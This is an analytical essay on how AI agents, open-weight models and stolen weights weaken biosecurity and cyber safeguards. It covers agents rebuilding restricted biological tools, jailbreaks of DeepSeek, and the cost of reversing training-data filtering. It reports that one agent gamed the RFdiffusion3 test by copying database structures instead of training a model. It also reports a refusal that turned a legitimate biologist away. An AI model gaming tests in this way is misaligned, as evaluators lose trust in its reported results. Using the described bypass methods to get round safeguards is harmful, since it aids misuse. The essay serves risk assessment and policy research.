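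The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include the leading developers. Its *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) also raises the concern that agents may be able to approximate what restricted tools do by using published papers and open software. This would weaken any policy that relies mainly on restricting access. The forum called for tests of whether agents can do this.

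Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) ran such a test for the UK AI Security Institute and SecureBio in *ReproBAIT*. It is the closest existing measurement of the point at which an access control stops working, because it varies both the agent and the difficulty of the tool and records the cost of each attempt.

### Twelve hours on one graphics processor

Muthupandiyan and colleagues asked four coding agents to rebuild three tools. One is a commercial program for designing molecules, which the researchers don't name. Its developers have described it in a paper but never released the code. The other two are public, so the researchers could compare the agents' versions with the originals. ProteinMPNN, from 2022, proposes a sequence of amino acids that should fold into a given protein shape, and RFdiffusion3, from 2025, generates new protein structures.

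Each agent had 12 hours and one Nvidia A10G graphics processor, which rents for about $1.62 an hour. It received training data and either the abstract of the tool's paper or the whole paper, and it had no general internet access. It could use any design but had to train its model from scratch. The study included three attempts for each combination of agent, tool and information, for a total of 72.

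Fidelity is the rebuilt tool's score on a chosen measure as a percentage of the original's score. ProteinMPNN correctly predicts 50.9% of the amino acids in natural proteins outside its training data, so a rebuilt version that predicts 57.3% has a fidelity of 112.5%. The rebuilt version is better on that measure, which the agent had been told to maximise, but it is not necessarily a better tool.

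To compare the tools' difficulty, AI models rated each one on the novelty of its design, the work needed to prepare its data, the size of its code and the computing needed to train it. Each rating counts as 0, 33, 67 or 100 points. A tool's complexity score is the average of the four, and AlphaFold 3 gets the maximum of 100.

| Tool | Complexity | Average fidelity, by agent and information | Best attempt | Mean cost per attempt |
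|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecule designer | 25.7 | 99% to 102% | 101.8% | $12.73 |
| ProteinMPNN | 42.7 | 68% to 110% | 112.5% | $19.22 |
| RFdiffusion3 | 72.9 | 0% to 23%, leaving out GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.0%, with unnatural structures | $31.24 |

All four agents matched the molecule designer. The measure was the share of output that was chemically valid, and the original already scored 97.5%, so fidelity could not exceed 102.6%. Few of the molecules were duplicates, and in every attempt at least 80% were absent from the training data, so the agents had not passed by repeating a few molecules known to be valid. But validity is a weak test, since a valid molecule may be useless. The task also covered only the first stage of the commercial product.

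The agents differed more on ProteinMPNN:

| Agent | Average fidelity with the abstract | With the full paper | Best attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 101.0% | 109.5% | 112.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 87.1% | 92.0% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.1% | 90.5% | 94.1% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 67.9% | 76.7% | 82.4% |

Someone rebuilding a tool can try several times and keep the best result, so the best attempt matters more than the average. ProteinMPNN's original training code reached 89% when Muthupandiyan and colleagues ran it for 12 hours on the same hardware, so three of the four agents beat it under these conditions.

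Withholding the full paper lowered fidelity on ProteinMPNN by an average of only 7.7 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5 matched the original with the abstract alone. For a tool this simple, a developer may gain little protection by publishing a summary and keeping the details secret.

Some of that success could come from memory, since ProteinMPNN is several years old and the agents may have seen its code in training. An AI judge found clear or suggestive signs of recall in 17 of the 24 attempts on ProteinMPNN, although on average at most 6.3% of any agent's code matched the original word for word. The judge flagged 3 of the 24 attempts on the molecule designer, whose code has never been public. Memory therefore can't easily explain the result for the molecule designer, but a new tool as complex as ProteinMPNN might be harder to rebuild than ProteinMPNN was.

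Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 come from Moonshot and Alibaba, two of the companies named in the American agencies' advisory. How much distillation contributed to these two models is unknown. If it contributed much, the weak protection of general models has also made restricted biological tools easier to rebuild.

### Why high scores on RFdiffusion3 don't count

On RFdiffusion3, GPT-5.6 Sol built a program that looked up known protein structures instead of training a model to generate new ones. Between 86% and 98% of the program's output was almost identical to entries in a public database. It still reached fidelities between 89.5% and 105.3%, apparently as good as the original, because the test counted how many of 100 generated structures a real protein could plausibly fold into. Structures copied from natural proteins pass that test, but the program can't design new ones.

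Claude Opus 5 did train a model, and its two best attempts reached 57.9% and 60.0%. Almost none of the structures from those attempts had beta sheets, flat folded sections that appear in 98 of 100 structures from the original tool. Proteins without sheets may pass the test more easily. Qwen3.8 reached 54.7% once, also with far fewer sheets than the original, and Kimi K3 scored zero in all six attempts. Muthupandiyan and colleagues count none of the 24 attempts as a clear reproduction.

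The agents may have failed because of limited computing power rather than a lack of skill. RFdiffusion3's own training code, run without adjustments for 12 hours on the same processor, also scored zero. No one knows whether a more capable agent could succeed within that limit, or whether these agents would succeed with more time.

Giving an agent more time costs little. The $31.24 average for RFdiffusion3 includes GPT-5.6 Sol's shortcut at $4.58, and the other three agents averaged about $40. For $1,000, an attacker could rent the same processor for about 600 hours, or 50 times as long as the agents had, not counting the cost of the agent. With the full paper and three hours for ProteinMPNN instead of twelve, Kimi K3 reached 72%, compared with its average of 92%, which suggests that time matters. This was a single attempt, and a different software setup reduced the score to zero, so a measured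 limit also depends on how well the tester has set up the agent.

### A boundary in complexity

The results suggest that a given generation of agents can rebuild tools below a certain complexity, K(a), so keeping the code secret protects only tools above it. K(a) rises as agents improve, and secrecy stops protecting a particular tool once K(a) exceeds that tool's complexity.

For Claude Opus 5, given 12 hours, one processor and the training data, the boundary lies somewhere between the complexity scores of ProteinMPNN (42.7) and RFdiffusion3 (72.9). No one has tested a tool in between. Both ends of the range are also uncertain. The AI models that scored ProteinMPNN gave it between 33.3 and 52.8 points. RFdiffusion3's score reflects the whole tool, but the agents only had to reproduce one of its simpler functions, so their failure is little evidence of where the boundary would be for the rest.

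The boundary also depends on how good a copy has to be. If a misuser needs 80% of ProteinMPNN's performance, all four agents are past the boundary. At 90%, all but Qwen3.8 are past it, and the boundary falls somewhere between 25.7 and 42.7. At 100%, only Claude Opus 5 is past it. An analyst would have to set the required percentage separately for each harm, because a rough copy may be enough for some purposes but not others.

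A developer could check a tool against such a boundary before releasing it. If the tool's complexity is well below K(a), vetting users mainly inconveniences honest ones, unless the developer can withhold something other than the code. If the complexity is only slightly above K(a), the access control works for now but will need to be replaced. The developer has to repeat the test for each generation of agents, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both released more capable models since the ones in ReproBAIT.

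The agents' own safeguards can make a tool harder to rebuild. Muthupandiyan and colleagues also tried to test Claude Fable 5, but it refused the task. An attacker would have to get past Fable 5's safeguards or use the most capable agent that accepts. Claude Opus 5 accepted and did better than any other agent tested, so Fable 5's refusals would not have protected ProteinMPNN.

### Keeping the data instead of the code

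ReproBAIT made rebuilding easier than it would be for most attackers by giving the agents suitable training data, a precise task description and a way to check their progress. The training data for ProteinMPNN and RFdiffusion3 came from public databases of protein structures. A misuser would have to supply all of this, so a useful copy would cost more than $13 to $31.

Collecting data can cost far more than training a model on it. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million to train in 2021 and would cost perhaps $50,000 on modern hardware. The Protein Data Bank, the public collection of protein structures used to train it, took decades of laboratory work and about $12 billion. An AI agent can write training code in hours, but measuring thousands of proteins requires physical experiments that it can't do on a computer.

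Restricting access to data may protect a tool long after restricting its code has stopped working, because agents can increasingly write the code themselves. Carter and Butchello point out that a competent user with enough computing power can recreate a model from its code and training data, and that a developer with unpublished data can control access to the model by controlling access to the data.

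The amount of protection that withholding training data adds depends on the capability. Righetti and colleagues think data may be a strong bottleneck but are uncertain whether every harmful capability needs new data. AI agents could also assemble a dataset from results scattered across published papers, and research funders are paying for new data that may be useful for both medicine and weapons. Researchers could help measure this protection by rerunning ReproBAIT without the training data and seeing how much fidelity drops.

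## When do openly available models make a safeguard insufficient?

A safeguard on a hosted model limits access only to abilities beyond those of the best freely available model. If an open-weight model can already do a dangerous task, even a filter that blocks every attempt on the hosted model may not prevent the harm, because the people it blocks can use the open model instead.

Switching from a model that refuses to an open-weight model that answers can take very little effort. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes an informal comparison in which a molecular biologist asked several models about a laboratory method for preparing patient samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, but two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, wrote full reports for $0.99 and $0.05. The biologist graded both reports above the answer from the older Claude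 Opus 5. One question graded by one person is weak evidence of which model is better, but a misuser could have switched just as cheaply.

### What a perfect filter can still prevent

How much harm a filter can prevent depends on the difference in uplift between the two models. Let u_c be the uplift ratio of the hosted model without safeguards, and u_o the ratio of the best open model. If everyone whom the filter stops switches to the open model, even a perfect filter prevents only

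(u_c − u_o)/(u_c − 1)

of the extra harm that the hosted model would cause. The attackers who switch still cause extra harm of u_o − 1 times what they would cause without AI. The table assumes a hosted model with a ratio of 6. It uses the same two invented limits as the earlier uplift example, half as much harm again and a tenth, but applies them to the harm from both models together.

| Uplift ratio of the open model | Most that a perfect filter can prevent | Loose limit | Strict limit |
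|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | Met | Met |
| 1.4 | 92% | Met | Exceeded |
| 3 | 60% | Exceeded | Exceeded |
| 6 | 0% | Exceeded | Exceeded |

The filter becomes insufficient once the open model's ratio passes 1.5 under the loose limit, or 1.1 under the strict one. Neither figure depends on the filter's strength, so the hosted model's developer can't delay this by improving the filter. Some people would give up rather than switch to the open model, so the outcome would be somewhat better than the table shows.

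### How far open-weight models lag

How long a hosted model's safeguards remain sufficient depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first measurement of this gap for cyberattacks, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert difficulty, and on longer simulated attacks on whole networks.

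On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model five months older. In the simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older, though AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than short tasks. Overall, these open models therefore lagged closed ones by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for the open models AISI tested from January to September 2025.

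Moonshot released Kimi K3 in the same month. In tests by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), it reached step 17 of the 32-step simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable US models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, and its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attack.

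One success in ten is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network also had no defenders, and failed attempts raised no alarm. On a real network, an attacker who needs ten attempts would probably be caught before the tenth.

The results place Kimi K3 between Claude Opus 4.6, from February, and GPT-5.5, from April, so by this measure it was three to five months behind.

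Kimi K3 was much further behind at turning software flaws into working attacks. UK AISI and CAISI tested this with ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading US models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The leading US models achieved the most severe outcome, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 achieved it for none.

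Other estimates of the lag depend on the test used. The research organisation Epoch AI found that open models have lagged by an average of four months in general capability since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months as of October. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a larger lag on those with private questions.

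| Source | What it compared | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Cyber, open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Cyber, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | General capability, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

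Developers can tune a model to a public test, even unintentionally, so the private benchmarks may give the more realistic figure. It is also unclear whether the lag is still shrinking. AISI's figure fell between 2025 and mid-2026, but Epoch AI's October estimate is at the upper end of AISI's newer range. The two organisations use different tests, so this doesn't show that the lag has grown again.

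AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps in cyber capability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. A lag of six to seven months would put those jumps in October or November. Epoch AI reported on October 29 that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. Firefox is real software rather than a simulation, but a published fix makes an attack easier to write by showing where the flaw is.

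### How long a hosted safeguard stays useful

If the first closed model reaches a dangerous capability level in month 0 and the first open model reaches it in month L, a filter on the closed model can keep that capability from misusers for at most L months. If another developer reaches the level m months after the leader, its filter can do so for at most L − m months, minus any time the developer spends repairing a weak filter.

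| Developer's situation | Lag of 10 months | Lag of 7 months | Lag of 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to reach the level | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Reaches it 3 months later | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Reaches it 3 months later and spends 2 months repairing the filter | 5 | 2 | None |

When openly available models go from ten months behind the leader to four, the period in which a safeguard can help shrinks by 60% for the leader and by 86% for a developer three months behind it. Delays that hardly mattered in early 2025 can now use up that whole period.

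If open models lag closed ones by L months, a filter on a closed model can stay useful for longer than that as long as the model keeps improving, because the filter then restricts access to capabilities that open models don't yet have. AISI reports that the length of cyber tasks leading models can complete has been doubling every few months, and that the doubling has sped up. If each doubling takes d months, a leading closed model can complete tasks 2^(L/d) times as long as the best open model can. With a lag of six months, that is twice as long if d is 6 and four times as long if d is 3. Faster progress therefore widens the gap in capability that the filter covers, but the world still has only six months to prepare before each new ability spreads.

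In a laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues estimated an uplift ratio of about 1.4 for the closed models of mid-2025. If open models trail closed ones by at most ten months in biology too, a rough guess is that they reached that ratio by about May 2026. A ratio of 1.4 is above the tipping point of 1.1 for the strict limit. But the trial's interval included no uplift, and AISI cautions against applying its cyber results to other fields.

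### DeepSeek's safeguards under attack

Open models would be less of a problem if their own safeguards resisted attack. In May 2026, FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards with requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model blocked every direct request, but when the testers used three simple attacks, its safeguards failed in 98% to 100% of cases in every area. According to *Security Stress Test*, the attacks took between 15 minutes and two and a half hours of an attacker's time and left the model almost as capable as before.

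FAR.AI ran these tests on DeepSeek's own hosted service. According to AISI, refusals are often easy to train away, so someone who has downloaded the weights doesn't need a jailbreak. If the developer later finds a weakness, it can't fix the copies people have already downloaded.

DeepSeek released a new version of V4 Pro in August and commissioned an outside evaluation. It agreed the fee in advance and had no say in the findings. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found the new version substantially safer than the April one, but its safety scores still fell by about 40 to 65 points on a 100-point scale when attackers adapted their jailbreaks to it.

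Additional guardrails around the model raised its scores under attack by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. These guardrails protect only the services that run them, so someone who wants to misuse the model can choose another host.

Concordia AI also found that the August version was less capable than the best open and closed models in all five areas of potential harm. It could help find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. For now, this limited capability probably prevents more misuse than the safeguards do.

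### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer who plans to publish a model's weights can try to keep the model from learning dangerous material by removing that material from the training data, which is called data filtering. Anyone with the weights can switch off a filter on requests and answers, but doing so won't give them knowledge that the model never acquired.

Researchers at Anthropic used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data, then trained models from scratch on the rest. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that this reduced accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge by 33% relative to chance, without affecting useful abilities. For example, if guessing would score 25% and the unfiltered model scored 55%, the filtered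 model would score about 45%, keeping two thirds of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing.

The larger benefit of filtering training data is resistance to tampering. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, describes language models trained on filtered data that withstood up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, of further training on dangerous material. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the work, says data filtering can be more than ten times as effective against such training as protections added later.

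Even so, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) calculates that reversing the filtering of the 6.9-billion-parameter model from *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing. The attacker would also need a suitable set of dangerous texts and the skill to train a model.

Data filtering also does not stop a model from using information that someone gives it. Maiwald and colleagues cite *Deep Ignorance* as evidence that supplying this information can weaken the protection filtering gives language models. A more capable model is probably better at finding and applying the missing information, so the same filtering may protect less as models improve.

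### Tests on protein models

Specialised biological models depend on data filtering more than language models do, because few have any other protection. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found that 95% of leading language models had some kind of safeguard, compared with only 1.4% of notable biological models of other types. According to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited data filtering to justify releasing weights openly.

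Maiwald and colleagues, who include researchers from AISI, tested how well filtering training data works on protein language models, which learn by guessing hidden amino acids in protein sequences. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on all proteins and some without those from viruses. They then measured how well the models could guess hidden amino acids, predict the effects of mutations, and predict which parts of a folded protein touch.

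The filtering was selective, and its effect grew with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, those trained without viral proteins improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins (95% interval 13% to 60%), but 99% as much on other proteins. This is unusual, since most safeguards protect less as the model improves.

However, the protection was uneven. A single family of viruses accounted for more than three quarters of the largest model's decline in ability to guess hidden amino acids. It was also the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident that the model had become worse at predicting mutations.

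The researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing proteins until the models matched the unfiltered ones. The table gives the computing cost of restoring the ability to guess hidden amino acids. Costs for the smaller models are converted at the rate the researchers used for the largest.

| Parameters | Cost to restore the ability |
|---|---|
| 35 million or fewer | Under $0.15 |
| 150 million | $1 to $1.50 |
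| 650 million | $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | $47 to $79 |

Maiwald and colleagues think the cost of restoring a model could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models, though the size at which that happens depends on how the cost grows. Between the two largest models in the table, it rose roughly in proportion to size. If that continued, restoring a model with 100 billion parameters would cost about $1,600 to $2,600. Between 150 million and 650 million parameters, the cost grew almost with the square of size, and at that rate it would be about $50,000 to $90,000. The $30,000 budget that Clymer and colleagues assume for novices would easily cover the lower estimate but not the higher one. Both estimates extrapolate far beyond the model sizes tested.

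The researchers tested one type of model and trained each version only once. They measured how well the models handle viral proteins, not how much the models could help someone cause harm. The costs exclude finding the protein data, although most of it is public. There may also be cheaper ways to restore the models' ability to handle these proteins than the one the researchers tried.

Removing some virus families from the training data had little effect on the model's performance on the others, so a model mostly needs data from a particular family to become good at it. This is encouraging for efforts to restrict data, because if a family's data is hard to get, a person with the weights and a few hundred dollars can't easily restore the capability the developer removed.

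### A weekend with Evo 2

The skill required is another obstacle, and coding agents are reducing it. The $760 weekend test by Righetti and colleagues at the research organisation GovAI used Evo 2, a model trained on genomes. Its developers had excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from the training data. In March 2026 Lukosiute, the AI engineer who ran the test, used the agent Claude Code to train Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans.

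The same work had previously taken a specialist several weeks. Claude Code did the hardest parts itself, including preparing the data, adapting the training code and running the training. Lukosiute mainly set the direction and helped when the agent got stuck.

The team used a score called perplexity to measure how uncertain the model was about the next letter of a genome. Guessing evenly among the four letters of DNA gives a perplexity of 4, and a lower score is better. On the viruses used for training, the median fell from 3.61 to 2.44. On a smaller set of viruses that the model had not seen, it fell from 3.60 to 3.09, a drop that was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). The training ended early, so a longer run might have improved the model more.

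The comparison with the specialist probably overstates the agent's contribution, because Lukosiute had training code that other researchers had published in the meantime, and a person without AI experience might have done worse. Righetti and colleagues consider the risk from Evo 2 itself low. They warn that measures which assume "coding is hard" may have "a limited shelf life", and they base this warning on the experience of running the test rather than on the perplexity scores.

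For data filtering, S(*a*) is the combined cost of computing, data and skill. Computing is already cheap for models of this size, and the cost of skill falls as *a* rises, so data will probably remain an obstacle longest, as with rebuilt tools.

### Licences, running costs and the case for open models

Publishing a model's weights does not give everyone access to every capability. Moonshot released Kimi K3 under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. A licence can restrain companies that the developer could sue, but it is unlikely to deter a criminal who runs the model in secret. Export controls could keep a developer from publishing its next model abroad, or from getting the chips to train it, but they can't take back weights that people have already copied.

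Hardware is a more practical obstacle. According to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, Kimi K3 is by far the largest open-weight model, with 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone fill the memory of 35 processors with 80 gigabytes each. Renting these at $4 an hour each, the price Maiwald and colleagues assume, would cost $140 an hour, or about $3,400 a day. Compressing the weights further could halve the cost. The expense would deter a casual misuser but not an organised group.

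Using a hosting company is far cheaper than using private hardware. AISI estimates that one long attempt at the simulated network attack costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.6. But the host can screen requests and close accounts. Someone who wants to misuse a model without any oversight has to pay for private hardware or settle for a smaller model.

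Open models also have benefits that closed ones can't fully match. According to AISI, users can host them without sending data to the developer, adapt them to specific tasks, and keep using a version that no provider can change or withdraw. Researchers need access to weights for some kinds of safety work, including some of AISI's own. A rule against publishing weights would give up these benefits, and would prevent little misuse if developers in other countries kept publishing theirs.

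The availability of open models also weakens the case for strict filters on closed ones. If an open model gives the same help, a refusal mostly inconveniences honest users, like the biologist whom Claude Opus 5.5 turned away. A developer could loosen its filter for such requests and concentrate on abilities that open models still lack, such as carrying out the most severe attacks on ExploitBench. However, the filter still stops some would-be misusers who lack the skill or patience to find another model. The developer would also need evidence that the open model is as good at the specific task, because the lag between open and closed models can differ by months from one kind of task to another.

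## At what capability level does weight security fall short?

Someone who steals the weights of a closed model can run it without safeguards, as anyone can when a developer publishes the weights. Refusals, filters and access controls usually fail for one user or one kind of request, and the developer can fix them afterwards. Theft defeats all of them at once, and the developer cannot recover the stolen copy by fixing them.

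RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) explains why an attacker would rather steal a model than rebuild it. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a stolen model would cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, but developers find that harder to keep secret than the weights. Models from Meta and the French company Mistral have already leaked, according to press reports cited by RAND, which considers at least one of them to have been among the best of its day.

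In an April 2026 incident, contractors at outside data-labelling firms gained unauthorised access to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors never reached the weights. If they had copied them, closing their access would not have contained the incident.

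Weight security also has to protect models that the public never sees. Anthropic told Axios that it trains many exploratory models it doesn't intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). So security must be strong enough for the most capable model a company has, which may be well ahead of the best one it sells.

### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff and senior people at AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights. It used the experts' views to estimate how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which should stop one class and all the weaker ones.

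| Level | Strongest attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their few top-priority operations |

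RAND also published a benchmark for each level, listing the minimum measures a system at that level would need. The experts largely agreed on the lists for SL1 and SL2. For SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 measures would already stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. A claim to have reached SL4 is therefore much less certain than a claim to have reached SL2.

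The benchmarks call for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. These counts allow a rough estimate of how much attackers can improve before a level fails. If an attacker has a chance f of getting through each of k independent layers, the chance of getting through all of them is f^k. If the highest acceptable chance of theft per operation is T, the level is adequate as long as f is at most T^(1/k).

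| Level | Chance of theft if f is 10% | Chance of theft if f is 30% | Highest tolerable f for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3, two layers | 1% | 9% | 10% |
| SL4, four layers | 0.01% | 0.8% | 32% |
| SL5, eight layers | 0.000001% | 0.007% | 56% |

If better AI raised f from 10% to 30%, SL3 would go from just meeting the limit to exceeding it ninefold, while SL4 would still meet it. The calculation overstates the security of every level, because real layers are rarely independent. An employee with broad access may get past several at once, and an attacker who finds a forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure machine bypasses them all.

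Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success. If each operation has a 9% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 61%. RAND's class for SL4 includes states that can run more than 100 such operations a year, although most of those operations would presumably have other targets.

### Later versions of the scheme

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, is turning the top level into a detailed standard. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation. The draft puts the weights on a network with no outside connections, inside buildings that follow US rules for secret intelligence, and physically limits how fast data can leave. It leaves open whether a private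 company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

RAND has since applied the same approach to research secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels of protection for the techniques that make models better. These techniques are harder to guard than weights because a researcher can give one away in a short conversation. A company could keep its weights safe and still lose the knowledge needed to train a similar model.

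### What developers have reached

Anthropic has published the most about its own position. In May 2025 it activated safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes this as a precaution in anticipation of more capable models. The security part of ASL-3 should stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, which makes it close to RAND's SL3.

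However, ASL-3 covers fewer insiders than SL3. In the same month, Anthropic amended its policy to exclude all sophisticated insiders and any insider working for a state. The earlier version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The exclusion matters because RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 also puts state attackers who use newly developed attacks outside the scope of ASL-3. According to ai.rud.is, the company says that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the bar of defending against them. The report lists ten security controls, but Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without saying which. Outsiders therefore can't tell how close the company's security comes to its standard.

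Less is public about the other developers. According to *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by FAR.AI, AI companies' security levels are not public, so any figure for them is an estimate. The talk also mentions that companies sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own computers. A company that does so fails a requirement of RAND's benchmark for SL2, three levels below the top, because SL2 requires weights to stay on servers.

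The stronger security levels have also become less binding. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) explains that Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company to protection against state-level theft at higher capability levels, with an exception if competitors did not do the same. The 2026 version lists SL4 as a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic's own firm commitment is to keep ASL-3 in place.

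### More capable weights attract stronger attackers

An attacker with a purely financial motive will try to steal a model if

V × q > C

where V is what the weights are worth to the attacker, q is the chance of success and C is the cost of the operation. A billion-dollar operation with a 20% chance of success pays off only if the weights are worth more than $5 billion. That is far above the reported training cost of GPT-4 or Gemini Ultra, so saving the cost of training would not have justified such an operation against either model.

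States can have reason to try to steal much less valuable weights, because they already maintain the staff and tools for other purposes. RAND warns that one more operation costs much less than developing the capability. If that operation cost $20 million, a 20% chance of success would justify an attempt on weights worth $100 million. States may also want a model for military or political reasons that a dollar value doesn't capture.

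A model's weights could become much more valuable once it can do AI research by itself. Thiergart and colleagues expect companies to get more of a model's value from using it to develop better models, and less from selling access. Their main example of a company that needs SL5 is one approaching fully automated AI research. This is the clearest published link between a capability level and a level of weight security, but it rests on a judgement about states' motives rather than a measurement.

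According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to grow as stricter customer checks and defences against distillation close off easier ways to get the same capability. A developer that strengthens its filters and access controls may therefore have to strengthen its weight security too, even if the model stays the same.

### AI makes each class of attacker more skilled

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, provides the best measurements of how AI hacking skill is growing. AISI estimated how long each of its hacking tasks would take a human expert, using timed attempts for over a third of them. It then calculated the length of task each model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this time horizon was 16 minutes.

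In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, and this estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of faster growth.

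Other researchers found similar rates. METR's results for software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an estimate of 5.7 months from the firm Lyptus Research, which tested hacking skills with ten professional security experts.

AISI's measurements have become least precise for the most capable models. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI limited its computing power. It also completed both of AISI's simulated attacks on company networks, including one that no model had finished before, which it completed in three of ten attempts. Because those networks had no active defenders and the model started with access to them, the results don't show how likely such a model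 would be to reach the weights of a well-defended AI company.

For weight security, it matters which part of hacking has improved. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw in software from turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test turning known flaws into attacks, and put Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead.

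The gain in finding flaws is less clear. After Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software, the number of serious flaws disclosed by 21 notable organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But the programme included up to $100 million in free use of the model, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending.

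Weight security still weakens when AI gets better at exploiting known flaws, because attacks on unpatched systems start sooner after a fix is published. RAND's benchmarks require a company to update its software more often at each of the first three levels. An update schedule that was fast enough in 2024 may now be too slow.

RAND defines SL3 by the attackers it stops, but a company can only install the measures on a list. If AI gives a criminal group some of the skills of a state-sponsored one, a company that meets every item on the 2024 list no longer has the protection that defines SL3. RAND expected its benchmarks to need corrections over time.

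Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents evidence that the gap between the classes is already narrowing. A politically motivated hacker, several financially motivated individuals and a state espionage operator each ran campaigns against many victims. Anthropic judges that such campaigns would have required many skilled people a year earlier. In a separate analysis, it found that the share of attackers it rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in one half of a year to 56% in the next.

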